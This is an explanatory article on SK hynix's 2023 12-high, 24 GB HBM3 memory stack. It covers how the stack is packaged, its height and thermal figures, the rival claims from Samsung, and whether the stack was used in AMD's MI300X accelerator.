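# SK hynix's first 12-high 24 GB HBM3 memory stack (2023)

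## What did SK hynix announce in April 2023?

On 20 April 2023, the South Korean company SK hynix announced a 12-high HBM3 stack, a memory component for AI processors and supercomputers. It consists mainly of twelve thin memory chips stacked vertically and holds 24 gigabytes (GB) of data. SK hynix, one of three companies that make this kind of memory, said customers were already testing samples. The previous stack had eight memory chips and held 16 GB. Both stacks are the same height, so makers of AI hardware could expect 50% more memory in the space they had already set aside.

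### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a way of packaging DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory in which almost every computer keeps the programs and data it is using. In an ordinary server, the DRAM chips lie flat on small circuit boards several centimetres from the processor. An HBM manufacturer stacks the DRAM dies, each a single piece of silicon from a wafer, and the stack then goes directly beside the processor. Each DRAM die in the April 2023 stack holds 16 gigabits (2 GB).

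A base die beneath the DRAM dies holds the circuits that connect the stack to the outside. Signals travel up and down the stack by through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical electrical connections that pass through each die. In a March 2022 text that TechPowerUp reprinted, SK hynix said a 12-high HBM3 stack has more than 100,000 TSVs. Microbumps, tiny solder joints, link each die to the next. The stack and processor usually sit together on an interposer, a slab of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. This wiring makes room for 1,024 data connections between one HBM3 stack and the processor, compared with 32 for one chip of GDDR, the memory on most graphics cards. With so many connections, the total data rate is very high even when each connection runs at a moderate speed.

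AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, need memory that is both large and fast. A language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, occupies 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. If the memory beside one processor is smaller than that, the operator has to split the model across several processors, which adds data traffic between them. Bandwidth, the amount of data that can move per second, limits how fast the model can write text for a single user, because the processor reads nearly all the parameters from memory again for each new word or fragment of a word (some model designs skip part of them).

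In early 2023, memory capacity was the more pressing complaint. Shilov (2023) wrote in *SK hynix Now Sampling 24GB HBM3 Stacks, Preparing for Mass Production* that capacity had become a bottleneck in training large language models, and that SK hynix's major customers were already putting six or more HBM3 stacks on one product.

### The release of 20 April 2023

SK hynix began mass producing HBM3 in June 2022, starting with the 8-high version. On 18 April 2023, Liu and Ju (2023) wrote in *HBM Supply Leader SK Hynix's Market Share to Exceed 50% in 2023*, for the market research firm TrendForce, that no other company was mass producing HBM3 yet. Two days later, SK hynix (2023) announced the 12-high stack in a press release.

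SK hynix said the stack has twelve DRAM dies and holds 24 GB, compared with 16 GB for the largest earlier HBM3. It also said that each die is 40% thinner than before, that the stack is the same height as the 16 GB product, and that it can transfer up to 819 GB per second. SK hynix assembled the stack with a process it calls Advanced MR-MUF, which solders all the stack's joints at once and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound.

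SK hynix had given samples to several customers, who were evaluating their performance. It planned to finish preparing for mass production within the first half of 2023 and said it would be able to supply the stack from the second half, as AI chatbots drove up demand for this kind of memory. It did not announce any orders or any products that would contain the stack.

The unchanged height mattered to buyers because HBM stacks, typically 700 to 800 micrometres high, stand next to a processor of fixed height. Shilov wrote in *SK Hynix Samples 24GB HBM3 Modules* that installing a taller 12-high stack there would be extremely complicated, if possible at all. Wang-su Kim, who plans DRAM products at SK hynix, said in an interview on the company's website that customers get 1.5 times the capacity from a part of the same size and need no extra room in the system. His colleague Hyung-su Sung, who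 tests the parts, said that with 50% more dies in each stack, yield (the share of stacks that work) and quality had been hard to secure early on.

### More capacity at the same bandwidth

The capacity is simple multiplication. Twelve dies of 16 gigabits make 192 gigabits, and with eight bits to the byte that is 24 GB. The bandwidth comes from the interface:

1,024 connections × 6.4 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 819.2 GB per second

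Adding dies does not increase a stack's bandwidth. A stack has 1,024 data connections whether it has eight memory dies or twelve, because the extra four share the existing connections. SK hynix also kept the speed of each connection at 6.4 gigabits per second. Capacity therefore rose by half while bandwidth stayed the same, so a processor takes 50% longer to read a full stack.

| | 8-high HBM3 | 12-high HBM3 |
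|---|---|---|
| DRAM dies | 8 | 12 |
| Capacity | 16 GB | 24 GB |
| Bandwidth | 819.2 GB/s | 819.2 GB/s |
| Time to read the full stack | about 20 ms | about 29 ms |
| Full reads per second | 51 | 34 |

The benefit of the new 12-high stack depends on how many a designer puts on the processor. By Shilov's figures, six hold 144 GB and deliver 4.9 terabytes (TB) per second, and four hold 96 GB and deliver a little over 3.2 TB per second. Six of the old 8-high stacks also hold 96 GB but deliver 4.9 TB per second, so a designer who replaced them with four 12-high stacks would get the same capacity with less bandwidth.

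The 140 GB model described above barely fits on one processor with six 12-high stacks, but it needs two processors with six 8-high stacks each. The single processor takes at least 28 milliseconds to read all the parameters, which limits output for one user to about 35 words or word fragments per second. Two processors reading in parallel could in principle double that rate if splitting the model between them added no delay. For many buyers in 2023, saving a processor was worth the lost speed, because accelerators were expensive and a model that does not fit in memory cannot run without being split.

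SK hynix engineers described a 12-high HBM3 with a higher bandwidth, 896 GB per second (7 gigabits per second on each connection), at a chip design conference in February 2022 and again in a journal article, *A 192-Gb 12-High 896-GB/s HBM3 DRAM* by Park, Lee and colleagues (2023). According to TweakTown, the company told reporters that this was the same memory it had unveiled in October 2021 at 819 GB per second, with its performance stated differently. For the April 2023 product, 819 GB per second is the appropriate figure because SK hynix gave it in the release and it matches the top speed in the HBM3 standard.

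### The samples and AMD

SK hynix wrote in the release that "multiple customers" had samples, without naming them. The only customer named publicly was AMD, the American designer of processors and AI accelerators. SK hynix named it in the website interview, which came out on 9 May 2023 according to Asia Business Daily's *AMD Also Gives a Thumbs Up*. The company also quoted Roman Kyrychynskyi, a corporate vice president for product management at AMD, who said that AI models continued to grow and to drive demand for memory capacity, and that AMD welcomed "the efforts by SK hynix to increase HBM memory capacity".

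The April release on SK hynix's website has the same remark, except that AMD welcomes the efforts of "our memory suppliers". The plural is more guarded because it includes any rival that also sold memory to AMD. It is unclear whether SK hynix made the wording more specific in May, because the remark may have been on the website from the first day or added later. The website version has a second date stamp, 24 October 2024. The AMD quotation is missing from the copy that SK hynix (2023) sent out through PR Newswire at the time, and from the one in DRAMeXchange's *SK hynix Develops Industry's First 12-Layer HBM3, Provides Samples To Customers* (2023), which appeared on 20 April. The interview is therefore the safer source for AMD's role.

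Neither wording means that a customer had bought the memory. When a memory maker samples a part, it sends working units to customers for testing. During qualification, the customer then checks whether the part meets its requirements and either approves it or asks the maker for fixes. Volume orders normally wait for that approval. SK hynix followed this order with HBM4, a later generation. Its 2025 announcement, carried by Yole Group (2025), said it had shipped samples and was about to start certification with customers. Testing can take months. Samsung, SK hynix's larger Korean rival, delivered samples of its 8-high HBM3E, the faster successor to HBM3, early in the second quarter of 2024. Hwang and Kim (2024) reported in *Samsung set to ship HBM3E chips in H2 after strong H1* that the qualification test was still running at the end of July and that Samsung was still hoping for orders from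 Nvidia.

A customer that accepts samples shows real interest by committing engineers' time to them, but it can test a competitor's part in the same weeks and buy that instead. In May 2023, SK hynix's team said customer verification was unfinished, and Jin-woo Park, who is responsible for HBM package products, spoke of working with customers to solve any issues. AMD's case shows how little can follow from a sampling announcement. *Samsung HBM3 from AMD Instinct MI300X HBM Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*, a later TechInsights teardown, identified the memory in AMD's MI300X accelerator as Samsung's.

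### In what sense the stack was a first

SK hynix called the product the "industry's first 12-layer HBM3". People often shorten this to the first 12-layer HBM or the first 24 GB HBM, but those broader claims are hard to defend.

Samsung had announced the same combination of 12 layers, 24 GB capacity and unchanged height in October 2019, three and a half years earlier. It said that it had developed the industry's first 12-layer packaging with TSVs, that the package was 720 micrometres thick like its 8-layer HBM2, and that it would soon be able to mass produce 24 GB HBM from twelve 16-gigabit dies. Shilov (2019), in *Samsung Develops 12-Layer 3D TSV DRAM*, expected mass production "shortly".

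Twelve-high stacks do not seem to have caught on in that generation. Two years later, Smith (2021) wrote in *SK Hynix Announces Its First HBM3 Memory* that accelerator makers typically used 8-high stacks. He attributed this partly to the standard for HBM2E, the generation before HBM3, which set a maximum height for 8-high stacks but not for 12-high ones. A 12-high stack was therefore not guaranteed to fit where an 8-high one did. Samsung's own package avoided this problem, but designers could not count on a second supplier to match it. Samsung has a good claim to having announced 12-layer, 24 GB HBM first, but there is much less reason to say it made such stacks a normal product.

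SK hynix had already announced this type of memory with the same main specifications. On 19 October 2021, SK hynix (2021) said that it had developed the first HBM3 and would offer it in 16 GB and 24 GB versions. For the 24 GB version, its engineers had ground each die to about 30 micrometres and stacked twelve of them, and the speed was 819 GB per second. The die thickness seems to have stayed the same, as Choi (2023) also gave about 30 micrometres in *SK Hynix unveils industry's slimmest 12-layer, 24 GB HBM3 chip*. In January 2022, JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published the HBM3 standard, which included 12-high stacks, as Design & Reuse reported.

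The company's account of the development doesn't quite fit these dates. Kim said in the May 2023 interview that SK hynix had put a 24 GB product on its roadmap in 2022, and that the 12-high stack took about ten months after mass production of the 8-high version began. Yet the company had announced in 2021 that it had developed HBM3 in both sizes. Both statements are probably true, because SK hynix probably had a design and perhaps some working stacks in 2021, then worked out in 2022 and 2023 how to assemble them reliably enough to sell. At the time of the 2021 announcement, Smith advised readers to be slightly skeptical of such early news because memory makers like to quote laboratory speeds.

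In April 2023, SK hynix announced for the first time that customers had its 24 GB stack, almost 18 months after first describing it. SK hynix can claim only to be the first company to announce a 12-high, 24 GB HBM3 stack and the first to say publicly that customers were testing one. *Samsung accelerates foray into fastest AI chip market* (Hwang, 2023), published on 26 June 2023, credits SK hynix with unveiling this type of memory first. By then, its rival Samsung had delivered its own 12-layer, 24 GB HBM3 samples, so SK hynix's public lead was at most about two months.

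## How did twelve memory dies fit into the height of eight?

SK hynix ground each memory die thinner, narrowed the gaps between dies, and changed its assembly process so that the thinner dies stayed flat while their joints formed. The new stack had to be the same height as the eight-die stack because the metal plate of an AI accelerator's cooler rests on both the processor and the memory stacks beside it, and their tops need to be level.

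At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Jaesik Lee, a vice president at SK hynix America, said that processor wafers are 775 micrometres (µm) thick and that a taller memory stack would stick up above the processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026). Through HBM3E, the industry standard allowed only 720 µm. A thicker processor would not easily solve this, because current factory equipment cannot take thicker wafers, as Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) point out in *Scaling the Memory Wall*.

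### The height budget

SK hynix has given enough figures to estimate the stack's dimensions roughly. If dies of about 30 µm are 40% thinner than before, the older ones must have been about 50 µm thick. *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack*, a 2023 conference paper by Lee, Park and colleagues at SK hynix, lists a package height of 720 µm for the 8-high HBM3, with 15 µm between neighbouring dies. In its May 2023 interview, SK hynix said the gaps in the 12-high stack were 13% narrower, which makes them about 13 µm.

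| | 8-high HBM3 | 12-high HBM3 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory dies | 8 × 50 = 400 µm | 12 × 30 = 360 µm | 30 published, 50 inferred |
| Gaps | 8 × 15 = 120 µm | 12 × 13 = 156 µm | 15 published, 13 inferred |
| Dies and gaps together | 520 µm | 516 µm | Inferred |
| Base die and everything else | 200 µm | 204 µm | Inferred |
| Whole package | 720 µm | 720 µm | 8-high published, 12-high "same height" |

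(There are as many gaps as memory dies because one lies between the base die and the lowest memory die.)

The 8-high and 12-high stacks come within 4 µm of each other in height, so the published figures are consistent. Most of the saving came from thinning the dies. Twelve of the old 50 µm dies with the new gaps would take 756 µm, which is over the limit even without the base die. Twelve thin dies with the old gaps would take 540 µm, only 20 µm more than the 8-high stack.

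The budget assumes that all the memory dies are equally thick, but Patel and colleagues note that the top die has to be much thicker than the others to survive handling. If seven dies were thin in the old stack and eleven in the new one, the thin dies and gaps take up 470 µm in the old stack and 486 µm in the new one. SK hynix would then have had to save another 16 µm elsewhere, perhaps by thinning the top die or the base die. Rounding could also explain the difference, since the totals match if the new thin dies, given as "about 30" µm, are 28.5 µm thick.

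### How the dies became thinner

SK hynix made each die 40% thinner, according to its April 2023 release. The company loosely credited TSV technology for this, but manufacturers thin DRAM by grinding the back of the wafer, as TrendForce has described, and the TSVs then connect the thinned dies to each other.

The two steps are closely linked, which may explain the phrase. A manufacturer etches deep holes into the front of the wafer and fills them with metal. It then glues the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds the back until the ends of the metal appear. A standard wafer starts at 775 µm thick, so a 30 µm die keeps about 4% of the original silicon.

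Such a thin die bends easily. A plate's stiffness is proportional to the cube of its thickness, so a die with 60% of the thickness has only about 22% of the stiffness (0.6³ = 0.216). The metal wiring and insulation on the die's front also expand at different rates from the silicon when heated, which makes the die curl, an effect manufacturers call warpage. Warpage matters most while the solder is molten, because a bump lifted off its pad then will not form a joint.

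### Two ways to join a stack

Up to HBM2, SK hynix stacked dies using TC-NCF (thermal compression with non-conductive film), the usual method in the industry at the time. A heated tool presses a new die onto the stack with a film in between. The film softens and flows into the gap while the solder bumps melt and join. The machine repeats this for every die.

The pressing tool holds each die flat, which helps when the silicon is thin, but its force can crack dies and damage bumps. Lee and colleagues add that pressing limits the number of bumps, because the film has to flow around all of them and more bumps require more pressure. Having fewer bumps makes cooling harder, since the metal conducts heat well. Manufacturers even add dummy bumps, which carry no signals, to conduct heat.

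With HBM2E in 2019, SK hynix switched to MR-MUF (mass reflow molded underfill). Lee and colleagues describe three steps:

1. A machine dips each die in flux, a liquid that helps solder stick, and places it on the stack.
2. The whole assembly is heated, and all the solder joints melt and form together.
3. Liquid epoxy molding compound (EMC) flows into the gaps and around the stacks, then hardens.

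Because MR-MUF puts little force on the dies, SK hynix could use more bumps. In a 2024 account of the process, the company said MR-MUF allows up to four times as many dummy bumps as TC-NCF. At a press conference that May, it said MR-MUF had cut stacking pressure to 6% of the earlier level and raised productivity fourfold (TechPowerUp, *SK hynix CEO Says HBM from 2025 Production Almost Sold Out*, 2024). The productivity gain comes mainly from heating a whole stack once instead of once per die.

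In return, SK hynix had to control warpage without a tool holding the dies down, and to fill very narrow gaps with liquid after the joints had formed. Lee and colleagues worked on both problems with 8-high stacks. They found that all the joints formed reliably if no memory die bent by more than 20 µm in either direction at 220°C. They then raised this limit to 30 µm by changing the order in which the machine placed the dies. Neighbouring dies from one wafer tend to bend the same way, so their curves add up when they are stacked together. Mixing dies from different parts of the wafer made the curves partly cancel out.

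Air trapped in the gaps caused problems. In one version of the moulding step, Lee and colleagues found voids about 200 µm wide in the middle of most dies. Turning the wafer face down helped, but some voids remained. The engineers eliminated these by laying the EMC in lines over the centre of each die.

### Advanced MR-MUF

The 12-high stack made both problems worse. Its dies were about a fifth as stiff, its gaps were narrower, and it had four more layers where a joint could fail. Gyujei Lee, who heads package product development at SK hynix, said in a 2024 interview that the existing MR-MUF process could not easily handle the warpage of the thinner dies.

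Jong-oh Kwon, who worked on the packaging, listed three changes in the May 2023 interview. The first was a new way of controlling the wafers during thinning so that they did not bend. He gave no details of how it worked.

The second was a brief burst of intense heat. SK hynix said in a technical explainer that it applies this heat to each die as the die goes onto the stack. The bumps under the new die fuse to thin pads on the die below, which holds the new die flat until the process is complete. Advanced MR-MUF therefore brings back some of the die-by-die work that the original process had avoided. SK hynix probably does this with thermocompression bonders, the kind of machine used for TC-NCF. Patel and colleagues report that Hanmi was the company's only supplier of these bonders until late 2024.

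Third, SK hynix filled the gaps with a new EMC that conducts heat better, pressing it in under vacuum with 70 tons of force. If that force was spread over a wafer 300 millimetres across, the pressure was nearly 100 times atmospheric pressure. This is consistent with the claim of low-pressure stacking, because the joints had already formed by then and the liquid pushed on the dies from both above and below. The vacuum removed air that could have left voids.

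The team struggled with yield at first because the risk of failure compounds with each added layer. Patel and colleagues give the example of a process that bonds each layer successfully 99% of the time. Eight layers then yield 92%, and twelve yield 89% (they print 87%, apparently by mistake). To get back to 92% with twelve layers, SK hynix would have had to cut failures per layer by a third while working with dies that were harder to handle. Patel and colleagues add that real stacks do worse, because small tilts that are harmless in one layer can add up over many.

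### How much better did the stack shed heat?

DRAM works poorly when hot, and heat from the lower dies has to pass through all the dies above to reach the cooler. SK hynix has published several figures for the improvement in heat dissipation, measured against different baselines.

| Improvement in heat removal | What SK hynix compared | When |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.5 times | Advanced MR-MUF with an unclear baseline | May 2023 |
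| 1.6 times | The new EMC with the original EMC | 2024 |
| 10% | HBM3E with 8-high HBM3 | 2024 |
| 36% | HBM2E with HBM2 | 2024 |
| 45% | MR-MUF with "previous technology", presumably TC-NCF | May 2024 |

The 1.6 times and the 10% can both be true, because the 1.6 times is for the material alone and the 10% is for the finished product, in which heat also has to cross silicon, insulation and solder. At the May 2024 press conference, SK hynix put the gain from the new material in Advanced MR-MUF at 10%. The 36% and the 45% seem to refer to the earlier move from TC-NCF to MR-MUF, although HBM2E and HBM2 also differed in other ways.

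The 2.5-fold figure may be a comparison with the old film. If it meant that the finished 12-high stack shed heat 2.5 times as well as the 8-high one, a later gain of only 10% from the same process would make little sense. Shilov reported in April 2023 that, according to SK hynix, liquid EMC conducts heat twice as well as the film. The threefold rise in productivity that Kwon mentioned in the same interview is probably also relative to TC-NCF, because an extra heating step for every die should not make Advanced MR-MUF three times faster than the original MR-MUF.

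SK hynix also applied the 36% figure to two different products. In its explainer, it gave 36% as the improvement of the 12-high HBM3 over its predecessor, but in the 2024 account it gave the same figure for HBM2E. The 2024 account is more believable because it goes through the generations in order, so there is no reliable figure for the finished 12-high HBM3.

The best measurement is in the paper by Lee and colleagues. They ran two 8-high stacks under the same conditions and found that the DRAM in the MR-MUF stack was 14°C cooler than in the TC-NCF one. They credited the extra bumps. This is good evidence that MR-MUF helped, but it comes from SK hynix, it concerns the original process, and the test ran at 2 gigabits per second per connection, less than a third of HBM3's top speed. (The abstract also calls the 14°C a difference in maximum temperature, while the main text calls it an average.)

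At the same 2023 conference, Samsung, which used TC-NCF, presented a simulation with the opposite result. According to Chip Scale Review (2024), Samsung found that the joint layer had 35% lower thermal resistance in TC-NCF than in MR-MUF. Both results could be correct if Samsung assumed equal numbers of bumps, because SK hynix's advantage came from having more of them. Each company had a commercial reason to prefer its own result, and no outside laboratory seems to have measured both kinds of 12-high stack.

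ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a set of live notes on SK hynix's talk, credits TC-NCF with lower thermal resistance and high productivity, and MR-MUF with better handling of warped dies. These notes appear to support Samsung and reverse most of what SK hynix had published before, most likely because the labels were swapped, either on the slide or in the notes.

### Would the process work for taller stacks?

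Some in the industry reasonably doubted that MR-MUF would suit taller stacks, since each added layer means thinner dies and narrower gaps, which MR-MUF handles least well. Choi Woo-jin, SK hynix's head of packaging and testing, disagreed at the May 2024 press conference. Daum's *SK hynix aims to retain top spot in HBM market* quotes him as saying that the momentary heating allowed the company to stack more chips. SK hynix also pointed to its 12-high HBM3, which it said it had mass produced.

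The later record supports him, at least up to twelve dies. SK hynix used Advanced MR-MUF for its 12-high HBM3E, which it began producing in 2024, and for the 12-high HBM4 samples described in Yole Group's *SK hynix ships world's first 12-layer HBM4 samples to customers* (2025). Financial News (2026) reported that by August 2026 the 12-high HBM4 was in mass production and customers were qualifying a 16-high version. SK hynix had shipped 12-high samples of the next type, HBM4E, in June, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026). The HBM4E samples almost certainly use a form of MR-MUF too, because Jaesik Lee said in August that he did not expect the main alternative to be ready for HBM4E.

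The HBM4 standard raised the height limit from 720 to 775 µm, without which 16-high stacks would have been much harder to build with bumps. Even with the extra height, Jaesik Lee described the main manufacturing challenge as controlling warpage and filling the gaps, which are half as wide as in 12-high HBM4.

The alternative is hybrid bonding, which joins dies without bumps. A machine places very smooth dies directly on each other at room temperature. Heating them above 200°C then fuses the copper pads and surrounding insulation on each die to those on the next, leaving almost no gap to fill. In the height budget above, this would save up to 156 µm, enough for five more 30 µm dies. A manufacturer could instead keep twelve dies and make each about 43 µm thick, which would reduce the bending.

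Hybrid bonding, however, requires extremely clean surfaces. In Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*, Pax Wang of the chipmaker UMC said that testing a die before bonding sheds particles, and that the surface must be free of particles when the dies join. Skipping the test is risky because one bad die can ruin an expensive stack. The heat benefit is also not fully settled. Hybrid bonding had the lowest thermal resistance of the three methods in Samsung's simulation, but *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* (2026) reports remarkably low thermal conductivity in part of the copper pad layer at the bond.

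SK hynix has made a working 12-high stack with hybrid bonding, but it would not disclose the yield, according to Zafar's *SK hynix Verifies 12-Die Hybrid Bonded HBM Stack*. In September 2026, Kim Ji-hoon, a senior director at SK hynix America, said the company would not adopt the method without a yield of 90 to 98% and a working life of three to five years, according to Herald Economy's *HBM 수율·수명 충족해야 하이브리드 본딩 도입* (2026). SK hynix now expects to use it in HBM5 at the earliest, mainly for stacks of 20 or more dies. Adoption could be delayed further because the industry is discussing a height limit of 825 to 900 µm for 20-high stacks, which would leave more room for bumps.

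## Did this stack give AMD's MI300X its 192 GB of memory?

There is no public confirmation that SK hynix's stacks were in the MI300X accelerators AMD sold. The MI300X, an AI accelerator launched in December 2023, needed 24 GB stacks to reach 192 GB, and SK hynix was the first to announce that customers were testing HBM3 of that size. But Samsung also made 24 GB stacks, and the only MI300X memory publicly identified is Samsung's. SK hynix's samples may still have helped AMD prepare the product.

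### The MI300X's memory

AMD built the MI300 family from a common set of parts. According to AMD's white paper on the design, four I/O dies carry data in and out of the processor, and each connects to two HBM3 stacks. The computing dies sit on top of the I/O dies. The MI300X has eight GPU dies, the kind that does most AI work. The MI300A, which has mostly gone into supercomputers, has six GPU dies and three CPU dies, so it can also run ordinary programs. Both have eight memory stacks, but the stacks in the MI300X hold more.

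| | MI300A | MI300X |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3 stacks | 8 | 8 |
| Capacity of each stack | 16 GB | 24 GB |
| Total capacity | 128 GB | 192 GB |
| Total bandwidth | 5.3 TB/s | 5.3 TB/s |
| Time to read all the memory | 24 ms | 36 ms |

AMD ran the memory below the top speed of the HBM3 standard. Eight stacks have 8,192 data connections between them, so the speed of each connection follows from the total bandwidth:

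5,300 GB per second × 8 ÷ 8,192 connections ≈ 5.2 gigabits per second

AMD's data sheet gives the same figure. SK hynix's stack could run at 6.4 gigabits per second per pin, and eight stacks at that speed would have delivered 6.55 TB per second, 23% more than the MI300X does. AMD may have chosen the lower speed to save power or to leave a margin for error.

### What the extra capacity was good for

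Llama 2 70B, a language model Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. That is more than the 80 GB in one H100, Nvidia's main AI accelerator at the time, and more than the 128 GB that eight of the older stacks hold. One MI300X can store all the parameters with 52 GB left over.

A model needs some of that spare memory to run. As it writes, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the conversation so far, because recomputing them each time would be slow. Engineers call this store the KV cache, for the "keys" and "values" in it. Its size depends on the model's design. According to *LLM-Inference-Bench* (2024), Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and stores eight sets of keys and values in each. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers, so at two bytes per number one token needs:

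2 (key and value) × 80 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB

A conversation of 4,096 tokens, the longest that Llama 2 can handle, therefore uses 1.34 GB. The table below compares one MI300X with two H100s, the fewest that can hold the model at 16 bits. It ignores the memory that other software uses and any delay from splitting the model.

| | One MI300X | Two H100s |
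|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 192 GB | 160 GB |
| Left after the parameters | 52 GB | 20 GB |
| Full-length conversations that fit | 38 | 14 |
| Total bandwidth | 5.3 TB/s | 6.7 TB/s |
| Speed limit for one user | 38 tokens per second | 48 tokens per second |

One MI300X has room for more than twice as many conversations as two H100s, though the H100s could answer each user faster.

AMD's launch announcement, which the distributor ASBIS reposted as *AMD Delivers Leadership Portfolio of Data Center AI Solutions with AMD Instinct*, promoted the MI300X as the only option on the market that could run a 70-billion-parameter model on one accelerator. This is true only if the parameters are stored at 16 bits. Many operators store them at 8 bits, with some loss of precision, and the model then takes up 70 GB and just fits on an H100.

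AMD also reported that a server with eight MI300Xs produced up to 1.6 times as much text as one with eight H100s when running BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Memory capacity may have contributed little to that result, because BLOOM takes up 352 GB at 16 bits, which fits on either server, and the MI300X has 1.6 times the memory bandwidth of the H100.

The MI300X's computing speed fell well short of its specifications. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an independent benchmark in which the chip reached about 620 trillion operations per second, against an advertised 1,307 trillion, and was slower than the H100. The survey attributes this to AMD's immature software. Memory capacity was a more dependable advantage because it determines whether a model fits at all.

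### From samples to launch

AMD announced the MI300 in June 2022 and showed more of it in January 2023, when it had only the 128 GB version. AMD announced the 192 GB version later, as Smith (2023) reported that day in *AMD Expands AI/HPC Product Lineup With Flagship GPU-only Instinct MI300X with 192GB*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April 2023 | SK hynix says customers are testing its 24 GB HBM3 |
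| 9 May 2023 | SK hynix names AMD as one of those customers |
| 13 June 2023 | AMD announces the MI300X with 192 GB |
| By 26 June 2023 | Samsung has delivered samples of its own 24 GB HBM3 |
| Third quarter of 2023 | AMD plans to send customers samples of the MI300X |
| December 2023 | AMD launches the MI300X |

### Did 24 GB stacks make 192 GB possible?

Yes. Smith wrote that the largest HBM3 stacks available in January 2023 held 16 GB, which limited the design to 128 GB, and that the new 24 GB stacks let AMD offer 50% more.

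AMD had no practical alternative to 24 GB stacks that year. Twelve 16 GB stacks also make 192 GB, but the package had room for only eight. Fitting four more would have required enlarging an interposer that was already a record size, about 3.5 times the area a chipmaking machine can normally print in one exposure, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI300*.

Memory makers could also reach 24 GB with eight dies if each die held 24 gigabits instead of 16. Those dies were coming with HBM3E, but Ju (2023), in *New AI Accelerator Chips Boost HBM3 and HBM3e to Dominate 2024 Market*, expected the major manufacturers to aim for mass production only in the second half of 2024. AMD launched the MI300X in December 2023, so it needed twelve-die HBM3 stacks, which either SK hynix or Samsung could in principle supply.

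### Did SK hynix's samples help AMD plan the MI300X?

SK hynix's samples probably helped AMD test the MI300X more than plan it. AMD announced the MI300X 54 days after SK hynix announced the samples, which is too little time to design an accelerator. AMD already had the eight-stack package, and it had known since October 2021, when SK hynix first described its HBM3, that 24 GB stacks were coming. It could therefore have planned a 192 GB version long before it had a working 24 GB stack.

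Working samples would have let AMD test whether the processor could communicate reliably with twelve dies over the same connections, and whether the stack stayed cool enough beside a processor in a module that draws up to 750 watts. The new stack had the same height and interface as the old one, so AMD had little to redesign if the tests went well. Good results may have given AMD the confidence to promise 192 GB in June, when SK hynix was still the only company known to have sent samples to customers.

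This is a guess about what AMD did with the samples. SK hynix said only that it had provided them, and the AMD executive it quoted discussed memory capacity in general without mentioning the MI300X. AMD may also have received samples from Samsung before the public heard of them.

### Whose stacks were in the MI300Xs that AMD sold?

The best evidence comes from TechInsights, which takes electronic products apart and analyses their chips. It found Samsung's HBM3 in an MI300X and called this the first commercial instance of that memory. One of its reports describes twelve DRAM dies in the stack, and another, *Samsung HBM3 from AMD Instinct MI300X Memory Floorplan Analysis*, gives 16 gigabits per die and 24 GB per stack. Eight such stacks make 192 GB, so Samsung's memory accounts for the full capacity without SK hynix's stack.

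Press reports before the launch also pointed to Samsung. On 22 August 2023, Hwang (2023) reported in *Samsung set to supply HBM3, packaging services to AMD*, citing industry sources, that Samsung's HBM3 had recently passed AMD's quality test for the MI300X. On 1 September, KED Global's *Samsung set to supply HBM3 to Nvidia, develops 32 Gb DDR5 chip* described Samsung as "known to be supplying" AMD after that test. Both articles come from the same outlet, so they don't independently confirm each other. Hwang also described the MI300X as combining a CPU with a GPU, but that description fits the MI300A. Still, Reuters stated in May 2024 that Samsung supplied AMD with HBM3, in a story Business Standard ran as *Samsung's HBM chips failing Nvidia tests due to heat, power problems*.

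TrendForce's *HBM3 Initially Exclusively Supplied by SK Hynix, Samsung Rallies Fast After AMD* (March 2024) reported that AMD had certified Samsung's HBM3 for the MI300 series "by 1Q24". That gives only the latest possible date, so AMD could have approved the memory in August 2023. AMD may also have approved it in stages, with an early quality test in the summer and final certification for volume supply some months later.

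The difference affects who could have supplied the first MI300Xs. TrendForce also noted that HBM takes more than two quarters to make, from wafer start to final product. If Samsung had waited for approval in August before starting production, its stacks would not have been ready until about February 2024, two months after the launch. If approval came in early 2024, the gap would be longer. Ju reported that Micron, the third HBM maker, skipped HBM3 and went straight to HBM3E, so only SK hynix could have filled the gap.

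This is the best argument that some early MI300Xs contained SK hynix's memory, but it depends on Samsung having waited for a customer's final approval before starting production. Memory makers can start earlier if they accept the risk of unsold stock. Samsung had good reason to take that risk in 2023, because HBM was scarce and Samsung was trying to catch up. TechInsights says Samsung announced in August 2023 that its HBM3 was available, which suggests that production may already have been under way.

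In his 2024 interview, SK hynix's Gyujei Lee said that the company had developed and mass-produced the first 12-layer HBM3 in 2023. AMD is an obvious candidate for the buyer because it had tested the stacks and each MI300X needed eight. But Lee didn't name a buyer or give a quantity, so the production run could have been small, or SK hynix could have sold the stacks to another company.

Only SemiAnalysis has specifically said that the MI300X used SK hynix's 24 GB stacks. It wrote this in June 2023, six months before the launch, and gave no source. It also expected the memory to run at 5.6 gigabits per second per connection, but the finished product runs at 5.2. SemiAnalysis may have correctly described AMD's plan or prototypes at the time, but its article can't show what AMD sold later.

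Ju wrote in August 2023 that HBM3 from SK hynix and Samsung went into Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI300 series, but did not say which company supplied which chips. KED Global reported a month later that Nvidia had until then bought HBM3 only from SK hynix. Ju's statement would be true even if SK hynix supplied only Nvidia and Samsung alone supplied AMD.

AMD was already sending samples of its MI300A accelerator to customers by June 2023, according to Smith. Two months earlier, SK hynix was the only company mass producing HBM3, Liu and Ju reported, so the early MI300As may well have contained its 16 GB stacks. In that case, SK hynix would have supplied the MI300 family even if no MI300X contained its 12-high stacks.

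### Could there have been two suppliers?

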